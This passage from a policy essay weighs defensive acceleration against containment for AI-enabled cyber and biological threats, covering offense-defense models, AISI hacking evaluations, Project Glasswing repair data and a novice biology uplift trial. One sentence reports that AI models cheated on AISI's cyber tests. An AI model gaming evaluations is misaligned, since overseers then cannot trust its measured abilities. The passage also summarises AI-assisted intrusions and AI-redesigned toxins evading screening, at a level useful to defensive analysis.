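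Besides defence at the target, Sandberg counts substitutes, such as the gases that replaced CFCs, and safety features built into the dangerous technology itself. One of his examples is the code lock that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s. The lock is really a form of containment, because it limits who can use the bomb. Many officers resented the locks and may have set some of the codes to all zeros. Sandberg concludes that safety features added late often fail.

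### Buterin's argument

The "acc" in d/acc stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin wanted an alternative both to speeding up all technology and to putting a central authority in charge of it. In *d/acc* (2025), his follow-up to the original essay, he imagines a new virus in 2042. Most buildings filter their air, and people carry testers that can detect the virus within days of its discovery. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when a tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the outbreak dies away in two months.

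Partial defences could plausibly stop an outbreak. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters halve this to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people take precautions that prevent two thirds of the infections they would otherwise cause, the average falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks. Nobody has to find out who made the virus or force the other 40 per cent to cooperate.

Buterin's case depends on four claims:

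1. Technology has done far more good than harm, so slowing it down in general is very costly, and whoever cheats will get ahead.
2. People can tell well enough which technologies help defenders, and can choose to develop those first.
3. Free and democratic societies do best where defence is easy.
4. Central authorities are often a source of danger themselves.

He concludes that people should develop defences quickly, and in forms that work without a trustworthy ruler. He accepts that restraint sometimes succeeds for a while, as with the limited spread of nuclear weapons, but he doesn't think it can last for ever.

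His main example of the link between defence and freedom is Switzerland, which is hard to invade and which he considers close to a classical-liberal ideal. He also mentions Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia, where many people long lived beyond the reach of any state. Where attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest.

Castles made defence easy, but they also helped lords to dominate the peasants outside. Buterin recognises this and says he wants defence like Switzerland's, not like feudal castles. The bastions of the sixteenth century are a harder case for him, because they restored the advantage of defence but mainly large states could afford them. Defence therefore seems to protect freedom only when ordinary people or small communities can afford it. Even then it isn't enough, since Afghanistan is mountainous and hard to hold but has rarely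 had a free government. Buterin's original essay, which Nielsen quotes at length, adds the condition that a country should be easy to trade with as well as hard to invade.

A mathematical model also suggests that more defence is not always better. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024), which had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are then enough to keep the peace. But when attack has the advantage, their welfare follows a U-shape, so a moderate advantage can be worse for them than a very large one. If the model is right, a defensive technology that only reduces a large offensive advantage to a moderate one could leave both states worse off. The model measures the welfare of states and does not address whether their citizens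 are free.

Buterin relies on the Covid pandemic to show the danger from central authorities. Governments had funded risky virus research that may have started the pandemic, though investigators still disagree about the origin of the virus. The World Health Organization (WHO) was also slow to accept that the disease spread through the air. But the WHO led the campaign that eradicated smallpox, which scattered groups of volunteers could hardly have done. The failures Buterin describes are a good reason to have protections that don't depend on central bodies, but not to do without those bodies.

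He also ran nine polls on Twitter, asking whether people would prefer a ten-year delay in advanced AI or a monopoly over it by a particular company, government or international body. A majority chose delay in every poll. Nielsen sympathises but points out that many of Buterin's followers are interested in alternatives to state-run money, so they were likely to oppose central control.

### Which technologies are defensive

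A programme that favours defensive technology needs some way of recognising it. Nielsen gives examples of how hard this can be. A nuclear force kept for retaliation can destroy a country, but its purpose may be to prevent war. A missile shield can make a first strike more tempting. Vaccines usually protect people, but a government preparing to spread a disease could vaccinate its own soldiers first and deny the vaccine to everyone else.

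Nielsen finds that well-informed people often disagree about whether a technology is "obviously" defensive or "obviously" offensive. Brain-computer interfaces, which connect a person's nervous system to a machine, might help people keep up with advanced AI, but they might also let a company or government influence what people think. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, could limit global warming, but it could also disrupt the Indian monsoon and the food supply that depends on it. Some people see geoengineering as protection, while Bostrom has warned against forms of it that would let one person change the climate alone. Bostrom's own advice in 2002 to hurry towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, looks odd today. He gave it partly because superintelligence could help to control other dangers.

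Even a tool for catching attackers can help them. Suppose a bank uses software to recognise forged letters. If a forger gets a copy of the software, he can keep revising his letter until it passes.

Buterin admits that any classification will contain mistakes, but thinks it is still useful. Sandberg also accepts that predictions often fail. For example, Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, claimed that it would make war impossible. But Sandberg thinks a technology's effects are easier to predict if the danger comes from its defining feature, or if it improves in small steps or spreads slowly. People could foresee that nuclear bombs would be far more destructive than ordinary ones, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Solar panels and seat belts are also easy to classify. For less clear cases, Nielsen recommends that several independent groups judge the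 technology and keep reviewing their judgement as it develops.

This objection also applies to containment, because officials have to know which technology is dangerous before they can restrict it. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces of different shapes reflect radio waves. Soviet censors saw no military value in his work and let him publish it. American engineers translated it and used it to design stealth bombers, which are hard to see on radar. Both containment and defence are easier when the danger is already familiar, as with plutonium.

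### Who pays for safety

People sometimes pay for safety without prompting. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952, and several Comets crashed within two years. Passengers and airlines could see the danger, so manufacturers had a strong reason to build safer aircraft. Nielsen calls this a safety loop. He thinks it works well when customers bear an obvious risk themselves, and badly when the harm is delayed, hard to measure or spread over many people.

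Suppose an air filter costs a café $1,000 a year. It saves the owner $400 in sick pay, and saves customers and the people they meet $3,000 in the costs of illness. The filter is worth having, but the owner would lose $600 a year by buying it. People benefit from this kind of protection whether or not they pay for it, so it is partly a public good, and markets supply too little of it. Nielsen notes that even the makers of the Covid vaccines received only a tiny part of the value they created. He thinks d/acc leaves open how to change the market so that safety is profitable.

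One of Buterin's two main answers is liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. He suggests applying it to AI companies and users, and to the owners of any equipment that an AI system hacks and uses to do great damage. A hospital or power company would then have a financial reason to secure its computers. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considers a tax on dangerous AI, which would work similarly.

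Buterin's other answer is new ways of funding public goods. He helped develop quadratic funding, in which a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets (100 × √1)² = $10,000, most of it from a matching fund. If one person gives $100, it gets only (√100)² = $100. The formula gives more money to projects that help many people, but Buterin concedes that it can become a popularity contest, in which obscure but essential work gets nothing. When he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, many people hated the idea. He took this as a sign that decentralised groups find it much harder to act against something harmful than to support something good.

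Sandberg makes a related argument for defence, which is that containment usually requires everybody to refrain, while a defence can be developed if just one funder supports it. If ten laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous project is safe, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will go ahead. This problem, called the unilateralist's curse, becomes an advantage when the project is beneficial. If ten funders each have only a 20 per cent chance of recognising a good defensive idea, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will support it.

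Once a defence has been developed, it still has to reach the people who need it. *The Dual-Use Gap*, a forum post about computer security, argues that plans to give defenders AI still leave out many people who need protection. Early public spending can help by lowering prices. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped has doubled, so after ten doublings a panel costs about a tenth of its original price. If air filters or vaccines followed a similar path, governments could make them affordable by buying large quantities early.

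The objection about lack of funding applies at least as strongly to containment. A country that pays to inspect its chemical suppliers also protects foreigners who pay nothing. The café owner gets some benefit from her filter, whereas a company that refuses a suspicious order only loses a sale.

### Defences that would come too late

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They told him that his programme might succeed if the world had fifty years, but that AI could match human ability within three years and far exceed it three years after that. Accelerating good technologies would then take too long, and governments would also have to slow the dangerous ones.

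Buterin largely accepted this in 2025. He would start with liability. If convinced that something stronger was necessary, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly approval from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The approval would apply to every such chip at once, so no government could quietly exempt its own army. He prefers this to export controls, which depend on trusting one's own side.

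This is containment, because it acts at the source. Buterin considers it temporary because he expects that in five years a laptop will be able to do what needs a supercomputer today. It also creates the kind of central power that he warns about elsewhere. Requiring approval from all three bodies makes it hard for any one of them to keep the chips running for its own purposes, but it also lets any one shut down everybody's chips. The lack of time is therefore an argument for containment, but only for enough of it to let the defences catch up.

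### Dangers that may have no defence

Some dangers might remain even if the world had plenty of time. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes "recipes for ruin", which are simple, cheap instructions that a small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody is known to have found one. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) is that continued progress will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself.

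Bostrom calls the present arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which police can't watch everyone closely enough to prevent every crime and no reliable world authority exists. People also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Suppose one person in ten million would, or 800 people worldwide, and all of them try. A defence that defeats 99 per cent of attacks would let eight through, as would containment that catches 99 per cent of attackers. Using both, if they fail independently, would reduce the expected number to 0.08, but even that could be too high if a single success is fatal.

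Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear bombs had been easy to make. Nielsen points out that electricity equal to a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only on the order of $50,000, so what protects people is the difficulty of getting the material. He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to take oxygen out of carbon dioxide, and a chemist who found out how to light the sand could set much of the planet on fire. Until then, the inhabitants would have no reason to think their world was vulnerable.

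Nielsen gives the name "friendly world hypothesis" to the contrary view that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear. He thinks d/acc is very sensible in a friendly world but only a good start in a vulnerable one. He expects people to eventually discover recipes for ruin if science continues under its present institutions. He also suspects that opinions on this depend on training, because physicists and chemists have a better sense than economists of how much power is hidden in matter, but neither group's intuition is strong evidence.

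Defence can still reduce the number of these dangers. Nielsen explains that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on its surroundings and on what people have already invented. A germ that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is already immune. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* adds that defenders can switch to a substitute when one form of protection fails, much as consumers turn to other fuels when oil becomes expensive. Once rifles were accurate, guards could no longer protect an American president just by keeping strangers away from him, but an armoured car could still protect him. Yet President Kennedy was riding in an open car when a rifleman killed him in 1963. A substitute helps only if people adopt it before the attack, and there may not be one for every danger. If there were an easy way to make a large black hole, for example,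 Nielsen thinks the only protection would be never to develop that knowledge.

This is the strongest objection to relying on defence, but it gives little support to ordinary containment. Licences and inspections work best when a technology needs large, visible plants, or when few people want it. A recipe for ruin would by definition need neither rare materials nor a large organisation, so containing it would mean controlling knowledge or people. Sandberg observes that bans affect research more than the use of existing technology, because most scientists work openly and depend on grants. Governments might therefore be able to discourage a dangerous line of work before anyone completes it, but they would have to recognise the danger early without advertising it to people who might pursue it.

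Bostrom considers how far surveillance might have to go if the knowledge did get out. In one scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously sends encrypted video and sound to computers for checking. Buterin cites this as an example of the central control he fears, since whoever ran the system could dominate everyone else. Nielsen hopes that designers could invent provably beneficial forms of surveillance, but he calls this speculative.

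### The "cult of the defensive"

The Course Correct argues in a 2026 essay that AI and biotechnology now have a "cult of the defensive", the opposite of the cult of the offensive before 1914. Its followers expect inventions to make attacks so expensive that they will need to rely on little else, a policy the essay calls naive defensive acceleration. The essay agrees that defence is especially attractive in these fields. Engineers usually make a product safer by releasing an early version and learning from its failures, but releasing a pandemic pathogen to learn from the results would be too dangerous.

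Its main objection is that a defence against one rival can make another more dangerous. In its story of three countries, the walls that A builds against B also protect C from its own germs, so C has less reason to avoid using those germs on A.

The story relies on some convenient assumptions, including that a wall stops nearly all travellers and that only fear of infection holds a rival back. But defences have had similar effects in practice. In the 1930s, Germany's western fortifications left Central Europe more exposed to German aggression.

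Sharing a defence avoids some of the trouble that a wall causes, provided that the likely victims get it at least as quickly as the likely attackers. Suppose A had developed a vaccine and published the instructions, as Buterin would prefer. C could vaccinate its own people and would have less reason to fear its own germs, but an attack would achieve little because A's people would have the same protection. The danger would return if C could vaccinate everyone while A reached only half its population.

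The Course Correct also expresses doubt that defensive technology will do much to stop great powers from using AI or biological weapons against each other. It argues that people who worry about catastrophes have put too much effort into inventions and too little into institutions that build alliances, investigate threats and deal with them reliably. A defence may also leave an enemy free to keep building weapons until it finds one that works.

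This last point supports containment, but containment can also have unintended effects. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to keep Saddam Hussein from getting a nuclear weapon. Some historians think the attack persuaded him to put far more money and people into a secret programme. In the story of the three countries, The Course Correct suggests that A might do better to ally with C. The Mohists also tried persuasion. Mozi went to see the king of Chu before his disciples had to fight.

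## AI in cyber attack and biological attack

Building defences first works only if defenders can keep up once attackers have the same tools. A model (a trained AI system) that finds weaknesses in software can help a thief or the software's owner, and one that can answer virology questions can help a terrorist or a vaccine maker. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the spread of AI skilled in hacking and virology would make it easier for hostile groups to cause a catastrophe. The two fields still need separate answers, because engineers can sometimes repair a program in an hour, while Britain waited about eleven months for its first Covid vaccine.

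### What happens when both sides search harder

If AI helps both attackers and defenders find more software flaws, it isn't obvious which side gains. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) presents simple models of this problem in which growing effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

The software model deals with zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the program's makers and users do not. A program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each searching at random. A flaw that both find is useless to the attacker, because the defender will deal with it. The attacker can therefore expect to be left with this many usable flaws:

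A × (N − D) ÷ N

For a program with 100 flaws, and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Attacker's flaws that the defender also found | Flaws the attacker can still use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

If an attacker and a defender each find ten of a system's 100 flaws at random, the defender will on average have found one of the attacker's ten, leaving the attacker nine to use. More searching by both sides helps the attacker until each has found half the flaws. After that, the attacker has fewer usable flaws left because the defender has found so many.

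In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that defenders gain little by looking for software flaws, because attackers are unlikely to find the same ones. In this model, his argument holds if both sides find few of the flaws, but not if they find most of them.

An army holding a long border has a similar problem. Imagine ten crossing points, each with room for one division from each side, where the attacker loses twice the strength of whatever force it meets. If each side has two divisions, the defender can place only a fifth of a division at each point. The attacker sends a full division to each of two points, loses two fifths of each, and gets the equivalent of 1.2 divisions across. If each side has five divisions, the defender can place half a division at every point, and each attacking division loses all its strength before it breaks through. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France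 might have done better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources, since cost was one reason the Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border.

Extra effort eventually helps defenders only if they can cover every point of attack and full coverage of a point stops attacks there. Defenders probably can't achieve such coverage against missiles. If they fire one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor works four times in five, 20 missiles out of 100 get through, and 40 out of 200. Very large numbers of interceptors would also interfere with one another.

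The software model leaves out some things that matter for AI. It treats the two sides' discoveries as unrelated, but if both sides use the same few AI models, they may find the same flaws. If both found the same 50 flaws, the attacker would be left with none, instead of the 25 left when discoveries are unrelated. The software model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search.

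Most importantly, the formula counts a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, although somebody still has to repair it. If each side finds 90 of the 100 flaws but the defender repairs only 30, the attacker can still exploit 63 on average, seven times the 9 that the formula gives.

Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect of automated searches for software flaws was uncertain. In the long run, they expected defence to gain decisively if tools could find most of the flaws in a system faster than programmers added new ones.

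### Skill, organisation and the aim of the attack

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that scholars lean towards thinking cyberspace favours attack, but have reached no consensus. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, rejects that view as dangerous and misguided. She argues that skilled labour accounts for more of the costs on both sides than technology does. Many attacks succeed because the attacker has a simple aim and the defender manages its systems badly. A company can make attacks harder by checking its programs before release, scanning for weaknesses and installing updates promptly.

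Her main case is Stuxnet, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium centrifuges. It exploited four zero-days in Windows, but Slayton thinks most of the expense was gathering intelligence. The attackers had to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure in the centrifuges, and engineers often pass on such knowledge in person, not in writing. She concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. But both sides thought the programme mattered far more than the money, so a determined attacker might still pay for such an operation.

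*What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, the longer Slayton article behind this brief, therefore counts the value of an operation to each side as well as its cost. In a later reply on ISSF, an online forum for security studies, Slayton describes the balance as specific to a pair of adversaries, much as Glaser and Kaufmann had done for armies.

If skilled labour is the main cost, AI that replaces some of it can make both attack and defence much cheaper. For example, if an attack costs $10,000, the defence against it costs $30,000, and AI cuts both by 90%, the ratio stays at 1:3 but more people can afford to attack. A defender that doesn't adopt the new tools still spends $30,000 against a $1,000 attack, a ratio of 1:30.

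### Simulated attacks by AI models

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company's network. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to gain full control of it, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, made by the American company Anthropic, was the first model to complete the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16.

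According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts by May, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a test involving industrial control systems, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. In July, according to the AI news site The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing all of The Last Ones.

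The result on Cooling Tower slightly weakens Slayton's argument about physical damage, but a simulated plant is unlikely to include the unwritten knowledge that made Stuxnet so expensive.

AISI also estimates the length of task that a model can complete without help. It measures or estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then finds the length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the figure for the best models was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Starting from 16 minutes, the figure would reach about 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

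This measure is now nearly too easy for the best models. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours, so AISI can't tell how far its ability extends beyond them. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), which understates what the models can do. But AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability tests, so some high scores may partly reflect shortcuts.

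These tests measure only attack. The simulated networks have no staff trying to stop the intruder, and the tests don't penalise a model for setting off an alarm. AISI says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Estimating the balance between attack and defence would also require knowing how much the same models help defenders, and at what cost.

Real attacks provide a little more evidence. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but only a few of the attacks succeeded, and the model's output sometimes included supposedly stolen passwords that did not work.

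### Finding flaws and repairing them

AI systems can repair software as well as attack it. In August 2025 DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, held the final of a contest for systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. The organisers had planted 70 flaws in widely used open-source programs. The systems found 54 of these and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. A repair took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

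In 2026 the British government tried using AI models to find weaknesses in code that its departments had already published. Teams from nine organisations identified 407 weaknesses in a month, according to the UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Using the models cost £13,000, or about £32 per weakness, not counting staff time. One weakness would have let a stranger run commands on a system used to develop an important public service. The departments repaired all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

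The teams learned that the choice of model mattered less than how they used it. Similarly, when AISI tried several models on its own cloud computing system, every model found something worth repairing. Defenders can therefore do useful work without the most capable model, though presumably attackers can too. The main difficulty in the government trial was checking the results, because the models flagged possible weaknesses far faster than staff could assess them.

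Repair has been much slower when the people who find a flaw don't control the program. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also searched open-source programs itself, many of which depend on small groups of volunteers. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 repairs, according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026), a computer security site.

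Early public figures of this kind lag behind the work because, as Anthropic explains, whoever finds a flaw normally waits 90 days before publishing it, to give users time to update. But five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted only 202 repairs. Another 2,096 flaws had been reported to maintainers but had no confirmed repair, and Anthropic listed 245 as withdrawn. Even if all the repairs and withdrawals concerned flaws reported by 22 May, about 70 per cent of the flaws reported by that date had gone more than 90 days without a confirmed repair.

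Some repairs may be missing from the count, because maintainers don't always announce them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thinks something is wrong with the data and objects to Anthropic's refusal to release the details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, which fits the British teams' experience. Still, by Anthropic's own figures, the number of reported flaws without a known repair grew from about 1,500 in May to about 2,100. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

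Corsi, Kilian and Mallah argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that defence usually takes more coordination than attack. The contrast between the British trial and Project Glasswing supports this. A department that finds a flaw in its own code can tell its programmers to fix it, but Anthropic has to persuade hundreds of independent projects to fix theirs. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the defenders have found many of the flaws but repaired few, which is when better searching can help the attacker most.

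Defenders may not have long to catch up. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI doesn't know whether open-weight models will match the closed models' latest jump as quickly. If they do, a flaw that takes six months to repair could still be unrepaired when anyone can download a model able to find it.

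A repair also doesn't protect users until they install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw is. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that for flaws that attackers went on to use, the average time between the release of a repair and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 5 days in 2023. Yet Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to repair flaws in the devices that connect their networks to the internet, and fully repaired only about 54 per cent of those flaws.

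Delays in installing software updates can do serious harm even without AI. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of the hospital and health trusts in England, two months after Microsoft had released an update that would have stopped it.

Some machines never get updates. The manufacturer may have gone out of business or stopped supporting the software, or a hospital may be unable to switch off a scanner for long enough to test a change. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending in Britain, reported in January 2025 that government departments were using at least 228 outdated computer systems, and that the government did not know how vulnerable they were. The usual protection is to cut such machines off from the internet and from most of the organisation's network. This form of containment helps even if nobody knows which flaws the machines have.

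An organisation can therefore keep up with cyber attackers if it controls its own code, has staff to check what the models find, and installs repairs within days. Small open-source projects and owners of old equipment are in a much worse position, and making flaws cheaper to find will not help them much unless repair and replacement become cheaper too.

### Why a pathogen can outrun a vaccine

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, but their model suggests that the difficulty lies in covering every possible attack. A vaccine usually protects against one pathogen or a few close relatives, so defenders can't prepare for every attack by stocking vaccines in advance. They have to start work on some vaccines after an unfamiliar disease has begun to spread.

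If 100 people are infected when doctors notice the disease, and the number doubles every five days, it will double 20 times in 100 days and reach about 105 million. A real outbreak would slow down as people became immune or stayed at home, but the calculation shows why small delays matter so much. If precautions stretch the doubling time to ten days, the total after 100 days is only about 102,000. If the doubling time stays at five days, but doctors notice the disease 20 days earlier and the vaccine is ready 20 days sooner, one sixteenth as many people will have been infected when it arrives.

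Most of the time needed to produce a vaccine goes on testing, manufacture and approval, which AI can't easily speed up. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days. The first volunteer received it on 16 March. Britain didn't begin vaccinating the public until December, with a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. AI might still help by designing a better vaccine, or one that protects against more strains.

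Even an existing vaccine can take months to update. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of Covid in November 2021, and within about two months it was dominant in much of the world. British and American regulators approved the first vaccines adapted to it in August 2022.

CEPI, an international fund for vaccine research, wants to have a vaccine ready for first use within 100 days of identifying a new threat. It plans to develop and test prototypes for whole families of viruses beforehand, so that only the last part of the design has to change. A modelling study in The Lancet Global Health in 2024 estimated that vaccines within 100 days would have prevented more than 8 million Covid deaths by the end of 2021. But this preparation depends on steady public money. In August 2025 the American health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the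 type Moderna had designed so quickly.

### Whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory

A person who wants to start an epidemic needs equipment, materials and practical laboratory skill, so a model that answers questions well may still be of little use to a beginner. On a written test of practical virology published in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions chosen to suit their own specialities.

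The best evidence about practical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet and leading AI models, and the other could use only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the group without it.

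These percentages represent four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it. One more success in the group with AI would have made the rates almost equal, so the trial can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. People with AI had a somewhat higher success rate on four of the five separate tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

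The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not quickly turn beginners into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about newer models, trained biologists, or a well-funded team with a year to practise. The participants didn't have to obtain materials in secret or plan an attack, and those steps might make the real task harder. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

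AI companies have since had to judge newer models without such a trial. They set thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. That July, OpenAI put its ChatGPT agent in its "High" category for biology. Both companies described these steps as precautions.

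In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a document on the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

This is consistent with the trial, which tested beginners with 2025 models rather than a well-resourced group with a 2026 model. If AI mainly helps people who already have skills and money, it will add fewer new attackers than many people fear, but those attackers will be more capable. The companies' judgements also deserve some caution, because they are assessing their own products and outsiders can't repeat all their tests.

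### Defences against an unfamiliar pathogen

AI has already exposed a weakness in the screening of DNA orders, a form of containment. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in the journal *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. The team designed the proteins on a computer but did not make them. Before publishing, it told the makers of the screening software, who updated their programs, much as software makers do after learning of a zero-day. The updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned toxins that were most likely to work. Screening can therefore improve as the threat changes, but it protects people only if suppliers take part, and it cannot help after a pathogen has been released.

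Early detection gives doctors more time. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage. Nobody in the city was known to have been paralysed, but health officials offered an extra vaccine dose to all children there aged one to nine. The scientists already knew which virus to look for, and a vaccine existed. To find an unfamiliar pathogen, a laboratory has to read all the genetic material in a sample and notice that something new is becoming more common. This costs more and may not detect the pathogen until many people are infected.

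Cleaning the air protects people from airborne pathogens even when no one has identified them. Ventilation and filters remove airborne particles, and ultraviolet lamps damage the bacteria and viruses in them. At a hospital in Lima, researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. About 35 per cent of the animals that breathed untreated air became infected, compared with 9.5 per cent when ultraviolet lamps were on in the ward.

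The evidence from everyday settings is less impressive. A randomised trial of ultraviolet lamps in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no clear fall in respiratory infections on its main measure, although a further analysis suggested a reduction of about 12 per cent. Lamps in shared rooms can't prevent infections that people catch elsewhere. Clean air also does little against diseases that spread by touch, food or insects.

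Still, clean air protects against many possible attacks at once, unlike a vaccine for a single pathogen, which is one reason it is so prominent in Buterin's d/acc programme. Clean air and early detection can be worth paying for even if they don't stop an outbreak. If together they slow it enough for a vaccine to arrive while most people are still uninfected, defence at the target can keep up. At present, few buildings have air cleaning designed for this purpose, and no vaccine for a new disease has been ready within 100 days.

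### Why one verdict on AI fails

The biggest difference between defending against cyber attacks and biological attacks is how long it takes to test and distribute a fix once defenders have found one. An engineer can test a software repair in hours and send it to a million computers overnight, at almost no cost per copy. A vaccine maker has to test its vaccine on people and manufacture every dose, and health workers then have to inject each one. AI that speeds up discovery may therefore get a software company most of the way to a repaired program but save a vaccine maker only a few days.

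AI can carry out much of a cyber attack by itself, because the work takes place on computers, but a biological attack still needs people in a laboratory. Cyber attacks are therefore likely to become more common first. Biological attacks may remain rare, but the worst of them could do far more lasting harm, because they would kill people rather than damage files that a company can restore from a backup.

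Partial protection also has different effects in biological and cyber attacks. A vaccine that stops transmission also helps unvaccinated people, but if most banks repair a software flaw, thieves can turn to the banks that haven't.

Both fields have exceptions. A worm spreading through old hospital computers is more like an epidemic than a theft from a well-run bank. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so after an attack doctors can give antibiotics to those exposed without having to work faster than the disease spreads.

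Corsi and colleagues point out that a single AI system can favour attack in one field and defence in another. The same model might help a bank fix a software flaw before thieves find it, and help a trained biologist make a pathogen that has no vaccine. The claim that "AI favours attack" therefore leaves out most of what a government needs to know to decide where to spend money.

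## Limiting who can use dangerous AI capabilities

A new vaccine may take most of a year, and a hospital may not be able to replace its old computers within a month. While these defences are being prepared, a government may try to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from attackers. Suleyman would call this containment, and it can work only while a few people control something that attackers need.

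Governments and developers can contain AI in four ways. Governments can limit who buys advanced chips and the machines that make them. Developers can guard a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, which anyone would need to run it. They can also choose who may use the models on their servers, and restrict what a system can access while it runs.

### The argument for non-proliferation

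Hendrycks and colleagues make the fullest case for such limits in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They treat rival states and terrorists differently. They expect that if a state seeks a monopoly over the most powerful AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. A rival might start by spying, then tamper with the training, then attack the data centre's power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre itself. No state can easily protect a large data centre, because burying one would add years of work and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

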